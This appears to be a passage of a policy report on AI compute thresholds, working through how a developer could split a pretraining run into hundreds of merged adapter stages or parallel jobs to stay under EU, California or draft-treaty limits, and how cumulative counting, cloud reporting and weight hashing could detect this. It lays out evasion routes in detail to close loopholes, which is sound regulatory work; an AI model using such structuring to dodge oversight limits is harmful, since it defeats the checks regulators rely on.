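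The clause covers "any" fine-tuning and applies the word "material" to other kinds of change, so a developer would have a weak argument that a small adapter stage is exempt because it is not a "material" modification. The law also defines a model weight as a number that training adjusts and that helps determine the output, and the numbers in an adapter fit that definition.

The law applies to "frontier developers", defined as persons who have trained or begun to train a frontier model and have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold. They must publish a report when they release a frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

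Under this definition, it matters who does each stage. Suppose every job in the European example is ten times as large, so the ordinary training takes 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and the 100 adapter stages together take 8 × 10²⁵. A developer that does both uses 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations and is a frontier developer. If it plans the whole chain in advance, the duties apply from the start, because the definition covers compute it intends to use.

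If a second company runs the adapter stages, the finished model has had more than 10²⁶ operations of training, but neither company has used that much compute. On the most natural reading, the law binds neither of them. A regulator could argue that the second company's total should include the compute it inherited, because the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the clause that counts the original run. That argument is hard to reconcile with the requirement that "the person has used" the computing power. The narrower reading also fits the legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

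Even companies with the same owner might try to divide the training between them. The law adds affiliates' revenue together when it identifies large developers, but it does not add their compute together. A court might disregard a subsidiary created only to run half of the stages, but adding affiliates' compute to the definition would remove the doubt.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to these definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered, which is difficult if coverage depends on how several companies divided the training.

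### How much further training should count

The European Commission's main argument for a high limit is that most modifications are minor. Its *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". In its guidelines, the Commission expects that few modifications currently use more than a third of the original model's training compute, though more may do so as companies use more compute to modify models. It thinks a modification of that size is likely to change the model in ways the original provider could not have foreseen.

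The guidelines cite no experiment to support setting the threshold at a third. Pistillo and Villalobos base their 15% on a finding that fine-tuning produced a statistically significant improvement of about 2% once it reached 14.4% of the original compute. A lower threshold would cover more large modifications but would do little about a run split into stages. Each stage in the example uses 3.2% of the original compute, so it falls below both thresholds unless the authority adds the stages together.

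The Commission's forecast also describes companies that have no reason to divide their work. Hacker and Holweg expect companies to arrange their roles and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and think they should. *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, an academic critique of the rules, likewise warns that the treatment of fine-tuning by successive companies could create loopholes.

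Hacker and Holweg object to the compute limit for a different reason. Even a small amount of fine-tuning can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model's behavior changes widely and unexpectedly, so a low compute figure doesn't show that a modification is safe. They think treating every fine-tune as substantial until tests show otherwise would be too burdensome for small companies, so they propose keeping the one-third limit and adding "consequence scanning", a simple structured check for major new risks. A company would become a provider if it exceeded the limit or failed the check. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would usually pass the check, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not, however little compute it took.

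This proposal would catch a dangerous adapter that the Commission's limit misses, but it would do less about pretraining in stages. Each stage uses ordinary text and changes the model only slightly, so checking one stage might reveal nothing wrong. Checking all 100 stages together would be more useful, but the authority would first have to decide that they belong together.

Cumulative counting deals with that problem directly. It would hardly affect hobbyists at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which would take about 310 million everyday adapter jobs to reach. Pistillo and Villalobos are concerned that a cumulative total would include training to align a model with human preferences, but this also matters less at that level because such training is usually a small part of the total.

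It is harder to decide who should have the duties once a shared model crosses the threshold. Under the April draft's test, a hobbyist who merged one adapter into a model just below 10²⁵ FLOP could have become responsible for assessing its systemic risks. The AI Office's condition that the modifier know the original compute would protect some people, but not those who start from a model with published compute figures. Exempting anyone who contributed less than a minimum share of the total compute, such as 1%, would protect both groups. But 200 companies could then each contribute 0.5% and avoid the duties, so the rule would also need to treat companies that coordinate their training as one developer.

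## Four adapter exemptions applied to one pretraining run

Suppose a developer wants to train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens. Ordinary training would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training. The developer instead trains 750 adapters of rank 128, each on 20 billion tokens, and merges each into the base model before starting the next. Three plausible wordings of an adapter exemption would exempt every stage. A fourth, which limits the total compute across all stages, would exempt almost none of the run.

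Nobody has shown that such a run would produce a good model. Gurung and Campbell's test of ReLoRA, one of the largest, was about 7,000 times smaller. Thinking Machines report general agreement that LoRA does worse than full training in settings that resemble pretraining, where the data exceed what the adapter can store. They cite research showing that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter, and put the information in ordinary text at about 1 bit per token. By these figures, each adapter in the example could store 4.4 billion bits, while the text of one stage contains 20 billion. The comparison is rough, because a model can learn from text without memorizing it, but it suggests that the stages are too long. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA sometimes loses more performance than full fine-tuning when batches are large, as they are in big pretraining runs.

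The example therefore tests the exemption rules rather than the training methods. It assumes that the run starts from random weights and every layer has an adapter, so the base weights stay fixed during each stage.

### Two counts of the same stage

In a matrix 8,192 wide, a rank-128 adapter has 3.1% as many numbers as the matrix itself. Applied to all 70 billion weights, that makes about 2.2 billion trainable numbers. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the share is nearer 2% in the larger feed-forward matrices.)

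*Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* counts adapter training as 4N + 6M FLOP per token, where N is the number of base weights and M the number of adapter weights. Thinking Machines' matrix-by-matrix count gives the same formula. For this model, the formula gives 293 billion FLOP per token. Applying the 6-FLOP rule to the trainable weights alone would give only 13 billion.

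| FLOP | One stage | 750 stages |
|---|---|---|
| Full-rank training on the same text | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Adapter training, all operations | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Adapter training, trainable numbers only | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.0 × 10²³ |

The lowest count leaves out more than 95% of the arithmetic and puts the whole run below 10²⁴ FLOP. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that technical ambiguities in compute accounting create loopholes in threshold-based rules. The ambiguity here is large, since the counts differ by a factor of 22. A drafter can remove it by specifying that the count includes every operation in the forward and backward passes, including those through frozen weights.

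A hardware-based count provides a check on declared compute. The European Commission's guidelines let developers calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the time used, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. On 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of peak, one stage takes 4.1 hours. A developer who declared only 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP for that stage would be implying that the chips ran at 1.8% of their peak speed.

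Even the full count may underestimate the compute needed for a finished model. In its largest original test, ReLoRA needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much text as full-rank training to reach the same perplexity. If that ratio held at this size, the run would take 6.6 × 10²⁴ to 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ordinary training.

### Four wordings and five kinds of training

The four exemptions differ in what they measure.

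- The fixed-base wording exempts a job if the original weights stay fixed while it runs.
- The small-share wording exempts a job if it trains less than 5% of the model's parameters.
- The per-job wording exempts a job if it uses less than 10²² FLOP.
- The cumulative wording exempts a job if all the training behind the resulting weights, including the job itself, comes to less than 10²² FLOP.

Both compute limits use 10²² FLOP because that is where monitoring starts under the draft treaty. The cumulative wording also needs a starting date, so the count below includes only training done after the rule takes effect.

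I compare four other cases with the chain of 750 stages. One developer trains the same model on the same text with GaLore, which compresses gradients but changes every weight, using about as much compute as ordinary training. Another trains parallel adapters, splitting each 20-billion-token stage among 256 workers and merging the average of their adapters. Over the 750 stages, this makes 192,000 jobs of about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each. A third builds the model from low-rank factors whose rank is a quarter of the width, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the fourth case, a hobbyist trains a rank-16 adapter for a published 70-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens, using 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

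A good rule would exempt the hobbyist and cover the other four. "Covered" in the table means that the ordinary limits on training apply.

| Training | Fixed base | Share under 5% | Each job under 10²² | Cumulative count under 10²² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of 750 adapters | exempt | exempt | exempt | covered from stage 2 |
| GaLore | covered | covered | exempt if split | covered |
| Parallel adapters | exempt | exempt | exempt | covered from round 2 |
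| Factorized model | covered | covered | exempt if split | covered |
| Hobbyist's adapter | exempt | exempt | exempt | exempt |

The fixed-base and small-share wordings each get three of the five cases right. The per-job wording gets only the hobbyist right if the other developers divide their work. The cumulative wording gets all five right.

Whether GaLore and the factorized model are exempt depends on how carefully the exemption is drafted. The fixed-base wording would exempt GaLore if the developer rewrote it as one-sided adapters, and it would exempt the factorized model if the rule accepted a base made of zeros. Under the small-share wording, the rewritten GaLore would still be subject to the limits at any rank above about 400, because a one-sided adapter of rank 410 has 5% as many parameters as an 8,192-wide matrix.

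### Why limits on a single job fail

The fixed-base wording does not limit the amount of training. A developer could exploit it without a chain, because a single adapter trained on all 15 trillion tokens would also leave the base fixed and so be exempt. Such an adapter would probably learn far less than the chain, since it could never change a matrix by more than rank 128. But the rule would still exempt 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training on the assumption that the result was unimportant.

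A cap on the trainable share has the same weakness, because the share has little effect on compute. Lowering the cap from 5% to 1% would limit the rank to 40 but cut the chain's total only from 4.4 × 10²⁴ to 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because most of the arithmetic uses the frozen weights. Together, the 750 smaller adapters could still make a full-rank change to each matrix. The lower cap might make the model worse, as the tests of low-rank adapters suggest. That is a real obstacle for the developer, but it does not limit training, and better algorithms could reduce the loss in quality.

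A 1% cap would also exclude some ordinary users, because adapters often amount to 1 or 2% of the model, according to Li and colleagues. At a given rank, the cap is stricter for smaller models, so a hobbyist with a small model could lose the exemption while a developer with a very large one kept it. For example, a rank-16 adapter has 1.6% as many numbers as a matrix 2,048 wide but only 0.4% as many as one 8,192 wide.

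The per-job wording limits the compute in each job, but the developer chooses the number of jobs. If the authority lowered the limit to 10²¹ FLOP, the developer could run about 4,400 stages of 3.4 billion tokens. Shorter stages might improve the model if the adapters in the original plan were too small for their data. The developer could also use this wording without adapters. Full-rank training split into 750 jobs takes 8.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per job, so every job is exempt under the original limit.

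California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, had a similar gap. As Pistillo and Villalobos read it, fine-tuning would not have counted if the starting model was below the bill's main threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such a model could therefore have received any amount of further training without being covered by the bill.

Combining the three wordings does not help, because each condition describes a single job, however many are run. Every stage of the chain leaves the base fixed, trains about 3% of the parameters and uses less than 10²² FLOP, so it would meet all three conditions, as would every job in the parallel version.

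### How the cumulative wording covers the chain

The first stage brings the total to 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP and is exempt. The second would bring it to 1.2 × 10²², so the developer would have to report it and get approval before starting. The exemption therefore covers about 0.1% of the run. If the developer continued without approval, the total would pass 10²³ FLOP in the 18th stage and 10²⁴ in the 171st.

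The result depends on counting all the operations. If the rule counted only trainable parameters, the total would not pass 10²² FLOP until the 39th stage, and all 750 stages together would stay far below 10²⁴.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose similar wording. They would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, "in one instance or in the aggregate". They prefer this to counting all fine-tuning, partly because there is too much of it for regulators to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama alone.

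A relative limit needs a fixed starting point. If the authority treats the first stage of the chain as the original training, the second stage adds 100% of that amount and counts. But if each merged model becomes the new original, the eighth stage adds only one seventh, or 14%, to the training that came before it. That stage and the 742 after it would fall below the 15% limit and go uncounted. The rule has to measure every later stage against the model at the start of the chain, or use an absolute limit, which needs no starting point.

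The large number of fine-tuned models is less of a problem than it looks, because cumulative compute is counted for each set of weights and the jobs that produced it, not for each model name. If 80,000 people each fine-tune the same Llama model, only the compute from a person's own job counts toward their result. The totals grow only when someone trains further on another person's result or merges several results. Five successive rounds of fine-tuning, each the size of the hobbyist's job, would total 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/700 of the limit.

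For the same reason, one user can't use up another's allowance. Someone who finds that a popular merged model is close to 10²² FLOP can start from the original published weights instead.

### Records of each model's origin

The authority can total the compute across a chain of training jobs only if each model comes with a record of those jobs. At a minimum, the record would have to identify each job's starting weights, resulting weights, compute used and any adapters merged in. A large developer's software already logs most of this. Records on public sites are much less orderly, and most models on Hugging Face are listed without their parent model.

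It is hard to decide how much compute to assume for a model with no training record. If the authority assumes zero, a developer can reset the count by publishing a model without its history. If it assumes that the model is over the limit, most models now on Hugging Face become unusable as starting points. The rule could accept missing records for models published before it took effect and require records for anything published later.

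Ignoring very small jobs to spare hobbyists the paperwork could also exempt the whole parallel version of the run. Each of its 192,000 jobs takes only 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so a floor of 10²⁰ FLOP would leave out all of them. A developer could get each job below almost any floor by using more workers. It would be safer to place the duty on whoever merges adapters or trains further on someone else's weights. A hobbyist who only publishes a small adapter would then have nothing to file, and the compute would still be counted if someone used the adapter in a larger model.

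The rule also has to define which earlier computation counts toward a model's training compute. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Anthony Aguirre proposes using a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result could have changed the model's output. The graph is traced backward through any AI models that supplied inputs, stopping only where a person changed the input significantly. It would include all 750 stages and all 256 workers, as well as the training of any model that generated training data. If a hobbyist fine-tuned a model on a few thousand answers from a chatbot, the model's total would therefore include all the compute used to train the chatbot, probably far above 10²² FLOP.

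The European guidelines are narrower. They count the compute behind reused weights and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including samples that the developer discards. They exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data and to train a "parent" model whose knowledge the developer distills into a new one. An adapter rule only needs to trace reused weights, because every stage in a chain passes weights to the next. But excluding parent models leaves a separate gap for distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that authorities account for compute savings of up to about tenfold when developers reuse models in ways such as distillation.

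### Merged adapters from many authors

When someone merges adapters from several authors, the count has to include all the training behind each adapter, regardless of its share in the merged model. In the parallel version, each adapter contributes 1/256 of the average, so discounting its compute in proportion would shrink the chain's total from 4.4 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²² FLOP.

Adding totals can also count the same training twice. Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and two volunteers each add 10²¹ FLOP to their own copy, bringing each copy's total to 6 × 10²¹. If someone averages the two copies, adding their totals gives 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is over the limit. The merged model actually took 7 × 10²¹ FLOP to train, because both copies share the company's training. The records therefore have to list individual jobs, so that whoever merges the models can count each job once.

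Some adapters will come with incomplete information, so whoever merges them may have to estimate their training compute. The European guidelines' 30% margin of error could apply to these estimates too. For an adapter with no figures, the estimate could be a cautious default based on the size of the base model. Even a hundredfold overestimate of a hobbyist's training run would add only 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 3% of the limit.

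### A starting date

If the cumulative wording had no starting date, it would also cover the hobbyist. Training a published 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so any further training of that model would exceed the limit from the first step.

Setting the count for existing models to zero solves this. A limit of 10²² FLOP then allows adapter training of the 70-billion-weight model on about 35 billion tokens, or about 3,500 jobs like the hobbyist's, merged one after another.

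The allowance is only about 0.16% of the original training, but the result could still be harmful, since Pistillo and Villalobos's example of a drastic improvement took as little as 0.1%. A drafter who worries about this could set a lower allowance for the largest existing models, though this would bring more users under the rule.

A starting date also gives developers a reason to train as much as possible beforehand and to claim afterward that newer weights are old. Published weights usually have a public release date. For private models, the rule could require developers to register a digital fingerprint of the weights by the starting date. Unregistered weights would then count as new.

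The European Union's treatment of older models shows how a transition can work. Providers that placed a general-purpose model on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Under the guidelines, they don't have to retrain a model when information about its past training data is missing, but they must disclose and justify the gap. A cumulative limit could accept gaps in old records on similar terms.

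### Ending the exemption when an adapter is merged

A drafter might try to save the fixed-base wording by adding that an adapter is exempt only while it remains separate from the base. The chain merges adapters into the base 750 times, and it would lose the exemption at the first merge, at the end of the first stage.

The condition would also affect people who merge once and stop. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) points out that a separate adapter adds arithmetic every time the model runs, which merging avoids. The extra arithmetic is small for a typical adapter, about 0.4% at rank 16 and a width of 8,192, though the delay can be larger than that figure suggests. The condition would hardly affect companies that serve many adapters from one base, because they already keep the adapters separate. It would mainly burden users with a single adapted model and people who share merged models.

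To spare them, the exemption could end only when someone starts another training job from the merged weights. The limits would still apply to the chain from its second stage, but they would also affect volunteers who fine-tune one another's merged models.

Either version needs a careful definition of merging, because a developer could combine the adapters without merging any of them into the base. Keeping all 750 adapters separate would greatly increase the arithmetic and memory needed to run the model, since together they would hold 23 times as many numbers as the base. But the developer could add the adapters to one another and store the sum as a single full-size matrix beside each original one, which would need only about twice the usual arithmetic and memory. The condition would therefore have to cover any training that builds on an earlier adapter, however the developer stores it.

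Ending the exemption when an adapter is merged may still leave the chain unrestricted. If the authority then treats each stage as an ordinary job, each one falls below the general threshold of 10²² FLOP because it used only 5.9 × 10²¹. If the authority instead adds each stage's compute to the model's total, the merge condition works, but only because the rule now counts compute cumulatively. A merge condition alone would also leave the single adapter trained on 15 trillion tokens exempt, because that adapter is never merged.

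### Whether adapters need an exemption at all

The cumulative wording exempts any small amount of training, whatever the method, and doesn't mention adapters. It therefore amounts to a general threshold with a rule for adding up jobs. This supports the argument that a drafter can set a compute limit for everyone and leave out a separate adapter exemption.

Like the draft treaty, a limit of 10²² FLOP already leaves hobbyists unrestricted. For a model of this size, an additional exemption would help only those who train adapters on tens of billions of tokens or more.

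A low limit does affect some training that is larger than a hobbyist's but may be desirable. Fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model with 1% of its pretraining compute, the top of the usual range, would take 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, so a company might need approval to make an existing model safer. One of Casper and colleagues' aims is that accounting rules shouldn't discourage responsible risk reduction. Exempting adapters would be a poor way to achieve this, because it would also exempt harmful fine-tuning and wouldn't help a company that trained all the weights. An exemption for approved safety work, with its own compute limit, would work better.

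An adapter exemption could matter more if governments banned all further training of particular models, even in small amounts, because no threshold would then protect hobbyists. But such a government would presumably believe that even a small change to those models was dangerous, and the tests of reinforcement learning with rank-1 adapters show that a very small adapter can change what a model does.

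The general threshold might also have to fall. If governments cut a limit of 10²² FLOP to a third every year, to match the estimate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, it would reach the size of the hobbyist's job after about seven and a half years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued, and they doubt that anyone could monitor them. They propose restricting research on better algorithms partly to prevent this. If the restrictions failed, exempting adapters would keep hobbyists out of the rules, but it would also exempt training of the size that the lower threshold was meant to control.

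## Detecting a large run split into smaller jobs

A cumulative limit works only if the authority can find the jobs and tell which ones belong together. Compute structuring means splitting or reshaping a job so each part stays below a threshold. The name comes from finance, where people break up large transactions to avoid reporting them. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect compute structuring, mostly with measurements they already take. Their method suits a chain of adapter jobs well, but it depends on providers reporting those jobs, so an exemption that kept adapter training out of the reports would remove the evidence it needs.

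### What cloud providers would record

Few companies own enough chips to train a leading model, so other developers rent them from cloud providers. To reserve the chips, a provider has to know how many a customer wants, of what type and for how long. Providers also measure the traffic between servers, the data entering and leaving a cluster, and its energy use. Some record how busy each chip is. Providers do not collect customers' code, training data or settings, because that would violate the customers' privacy.

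None of these measurements directly shows whether a job trains an adapter. In the example of 750 adapters for a 70-billion-weight model, each stage takes about 70% as much arithmetic as full training on the same text. A provider that saw only the amount of computation could mistake a stage for full training on less text. An adapter exemption in the reporting rules would therefore depend on the customer's description of the job or on access to the customer's code.

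Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier training run and that these providers verify their customers' identities. They also assume that providers share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator, identifying customers by code instead of name. This sharing is only partly in place, and an international version would need the United States, the European Union and China to cooperate.

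Finally, they assume that the developer is in a hurry. A frontier run typically takes about 100 days, and they assume that no developer will accept more than about 18 months. They count it as a success if avoiding detection stretches a run to three years or more, because other developers will have moved far ahead by then.

These assumptions fit California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations better than the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. At 40% of peak speed, 1,000 H100 chips reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, and many more than ten companies can supply 1,000 chips.

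### Sorting the jobs and adding them up

If a customer says a job is training, the method classifies it as training. Otherwise, it compares the job's total operations, operations per second and bandwidth between servers with a threshold for each. A job that reaches all three thresholds counts as training, and a job that reaches only one or two counts as potential training. Small jobs can add up to a large one, so the threshold for total operations has to be well below the legal limit. For a limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴.

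The provider or regulator then adds up each customer's jobs over time.

1. Collect all the customer's jobs that might be training.
2. Add up the operations of jobs that ran one after another, and divide by the time they took.
3. Do the same for jobs that ran side by side and exchanged more than a set amount of data.
4. Repeat the sum with both kinds of job together.
5. Inspect the customer if any total or rate, over any period, reaches its threshold.

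The rate threshold is low enough that a run staying below it would take three to four years to reach the total compute limit. For a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and three years, the threshold is about 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, the output of 27 H100s at 40% of peak. If the developer of the 750 adapters used 1,000 H100s, the first stage would run at about 37 times this rate, even though it would use only 0.6% of the total limit. Staying below the threshold would make the whole chain take about 13 years. Splitting the stages further would not change the total compute or the rate.

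In this method, a customer's declaration can put a job into the training class but can't take it out. An adapter exemption would let a declaration take jobs out. The developer could truthfully label all 750 stages as adapter training, and the customer's total would be zero. A drafter who wants to exempt adapters from a limit could still keep them in the reports. Keeping them there would rarely affect hobbyists, whose jobs are usually below all three thresholds.

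Such a sensitive test would raise false alarms. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would flag any customer that kept more than 27 chips busy, including one that only ran a chatbot. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to a missed training run, and they expect few such inspections because few companies can afford frontier training. Their view is reasonable for a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, where the test would flag only customers using more than about 2,700 chips, but less so for the lower limit.

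Seferis and Fist don't report how often the method would raise false alarms or miss a real run. They work through possible scenarios and argue that the method would handle them, but they don't test it on records of real jobs. They say the records that some providers have published don't represent frontier training.

The method also adds up jobs by customer, not by model. A company that trains 750 unrelated adapters for its clients looks the same as one that trains a chain of 750. If 750 companies each train one stage of a chain, the method doesn't add their jobs together.

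### Parallel jobs and the case against thresholds

Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if parallel jobs could train one model while exchanging almost no data. They consider this unlikely for now because even a thousandfold cut in traffic would leave a large, regular flow of data in a frontier run, and because the experiments they cite used only four servers with eight chips each.

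Both arguments have become weaker. By the earlier estimate, parallel adapters that merge every 300 steps need about 2,100 times less traffic than ordinary training. Larger experiments have followed, including Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-weight model whose developers compressed the updates 146-fold with negligible loss of quality (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). Regular traffic can also be hard to recognize. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, note that the sites in one internet-wide run synchronized only every 38 minutes, and that developers could probably disguise the pattern further.

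The sorting step has another gap, because it drops small jobs before the adding begins. Seferis and Fist allow for this by lowering the threshold for total operations, but they keep the rate threshold unchanged because they assume that rates don't add across jobs, which is true only when the jobs run one after another. A run divided among many small workers operating at the same time could therefore be left out of the count. A lower rate threshold for sorting would help, but it would also cause more false alarms.

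The policy writer Dean Ball is more skeptical about thresholds. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written after the veto of SB 1047, Ball discusses rules that would make data centers identify any customer renting enough compute to train a large model. Ball argues that such a rule gives people who want to avoid it "precise instructions" to divide the run among facilities and stay below the threshold at each. Ball was not sure this would work, because it was unclear whether a run could span data centers with different owners or chip types, or how many sites it could use. But Ball expected progress because nearly everyone in AI research would gain from better methods.

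Ball's argument is strong against a threshold that each data center applies on its own. Seferis and Fist avoid this problem by having providers identify all their customers and pool their reports. Their argument is stronger than Ball's for adapters trained one after another, because splitting the chain doesn't hide its total compute or the rate at which it uses compute. For parallel training, the evidence has shifted toward Ball's view. Rahman cites experiments that mixed different types of chip in one run without harming the model, which answers one of Ball's doubts.

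According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Mueller goes further and argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing", so governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. In Rahman's model, a run wastes more compute as it is split across more copies of the AI system, so splitting up a large run takes more chips, and authorities can track chip sales. Kryś and colleagues likewise conclude that the new methods change how developers use compute but do not reduce the amount they need. Ball also objects that as compute gets cheaper and algorithms improve, a fixed threshold covers more small companies, while a higher one misses capable models. This objection is harder to answer because better detection would not solve the problem.

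### Linking jobs through their weights

Each job in a chain starts from the previous job's weights, so a record of those weights can link the jobs even when different companies run them. The record can be a hash, which is a short code computed from the weights file. Changing a single number in the file gives a completely different hash. Inspectors can compare hashes without seeing the model.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that software built into AI chips save a copy of the weights in memory at random times and record its hash. The developer would keep a transcript of each run, with the data, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the transcripts of the runs that produced them. They would then rerun short segments of those runs on a secure cluster to check that the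 transcripts are genuine.

A hash alone doesn't show whether it came from a large run or a small one, so Shavit's scheme requires transcripts for small runs too. If adapter jobs were exempt from this requirement, a developer could claim that any unmatched hash came from an adapter job.

Linking the jobs also greatly reduces the number of chips that inspectors have to check. Shavit calculates how many checks would give them a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days. For an owner with 100,000 chips, a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes 771 checks a year, and a run of 3.1 × 10²³ takes 24,300. The number of checks is inversely proportional to the size of the run. For a run as large as the whole 750-adapter chain, about 1,700 checks a year would be enough if the records led from any one stage to the rest. Catching jobs as small as a single stage would take about 1.3 million checks a year,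 or 13 for every chip.

Shavit anticipates that a developer might report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last one ended. To prevent this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from random weights generated with a known program and a short seed, so that inspectors can regenerate them. An adapter job can't meet this requirement, because its base is already a trained model. A rule that allows adapters could instead require the base model's hash to match that of a registered model or the output of an earlier recorded job.

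The fixed base makes this check easier. In ordinary training, each saved copy of the weights has a different hash, but during an adapter stage the base's hash stays the same. That hash would match a published model in a hobbyist's job but not in the later stages of a chain, where the inspector could ask where the base came from. The registry would need several hashes for each model, because large models are split across many chips and rounding the weights changes the hash.

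Merging makes it hard to trace one job to the next, because the merged matrix W + sBA has a new hash with no visible connection to the old one. A log of training jobs might also omit the merge, since merging is not training. The rule would have to require developers to record each merge separately, including the scaling factor and the hashes of the old base, every adapter and the result. In the parallel version of the run, each merge record would list 256 adapters.

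An inspector who has the old base, the adapter and the new base can check a merge by repeating it. In the 750-adapter example, each merge takes less than a tenth of a second of arithmetic on an H100, so inspectors could check them all. Different chips may round the sums slightly differently, so inspectors should compare the numbers as well as the hashes. If the developer has deleted the adapter, inspectors can still link the two bases because the difference between them has low rank. They can't do this if the old base is gone too.

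Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but not that a job produced the weights the way the developer describes. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed tests for this, which rely on a model memorizing its most recent training data best. They trained a 124-million-weight GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved the weights every 1,000 steps. Memorization of each block of data was strongest in the copy saved immediately after training on that block, then faded in later copies. Testing 1% of the data was enough to detect this pattern. The tests used 1.3% as much compute as the training, not counting any segments that inspectors rerun.

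Choi and colleagues also simulated a developer who joins the beginning of one run to the end of another to hide the training in between. The weights changed abruptly at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no lasting memorization of the earlier data. A developer who passed off a late job in a chain as a fresh adapter on a published model should leave a similar jump, because the published weights would be far from the weights the job actually started from.

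Extra data that a developer adds to a declared job are harder to detect. The memory test can't find them, because inspectors don't know what to look for. Rerunning the right segment exposed additions as small as 5%, but modest additions to a few segments could go undetected. The tests also don't cover reinforcement learning, where the data are unknown in advance, and they require the developer to disclose data, weights and code. Nobody appears to have tried them on adapter chains. A small adapter may memorize less of its data than a full model does, which would make the tests less sensitive.

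### When a state owns the data centers

A government that owns its data centers can falsify their reports, so a rival government needs other evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) propose that inspectors find the chips and then account for how each data center uses them. The operator declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun parts of some jobs in a data center that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a forbidden run.

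An adapter exemption would leave a large amount of chip time unverified. A country with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours a year. The 750-adapter chain takes about 3.1 million of them, or 3.5%, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 0.8%. If exempt adapter jobs used more chip-hours than a forbidden run needs, inspectors could not rule out that run from the accounts, even if they verified everything else.

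Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' task into four parts: confirming that declared jobs happened as described, that those jobs followed the rules, that known data centers ran nothing else, and that no hidden data centers exist. They note that small violations in different parts could combine into a large one, and suggest allowing for this by, for example, halving the thresholds. Halving them would not stop a chain of 750 jobs that are each below 1% of the limit. If the rule exempts adapters, the chain isn't a violation, so better verification won't help.

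The same paper describes six kinds of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record traffic between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Traffic recorders could be especially useful for checking an adapter claim, because chips training an adapter would normally share gradients only for the adapter. But until researchers solve a long list of problems, someone with enough skill could probably defeat the technical methods.

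Whistleblower programs and interviews need much less preparation. They work best when staff can recognize a violation, but employees who train exempt adapters would have no violation to report.

Some evidence can be gathered without cooperation from the country under suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists satellite images, customs records, financial intelligence, energy monitoring and whistleblowers. Energy use gives a rough estimate of a site's total compute however the operator divides the jobs, but it may reveal only large violations. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can make up for missing technology. Inspectors allowed to enter a data center and read the code can classify its jobs today, but few governments would welcome them.

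### Limits on network bandwidth

Scher and Thiergart also propose a limit that inspectors could check without seeing any code. It would divide chips into pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. A pod could still run a chatbot, which only takes in and produces text, but it could not usefully join other pods in a large training run, because the pods would have to exchange gradients.

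By one estimate, a pod working on the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model needs 131 GB a second of bandwidth for ordinary parallel training and 85 KB a second for text. If developers compressed the gradients 100-fold and exchanged them 100 times less often, training would need 13.1 MB a second. A limit of 125 KB a second would still slow such a run about 100-fold.

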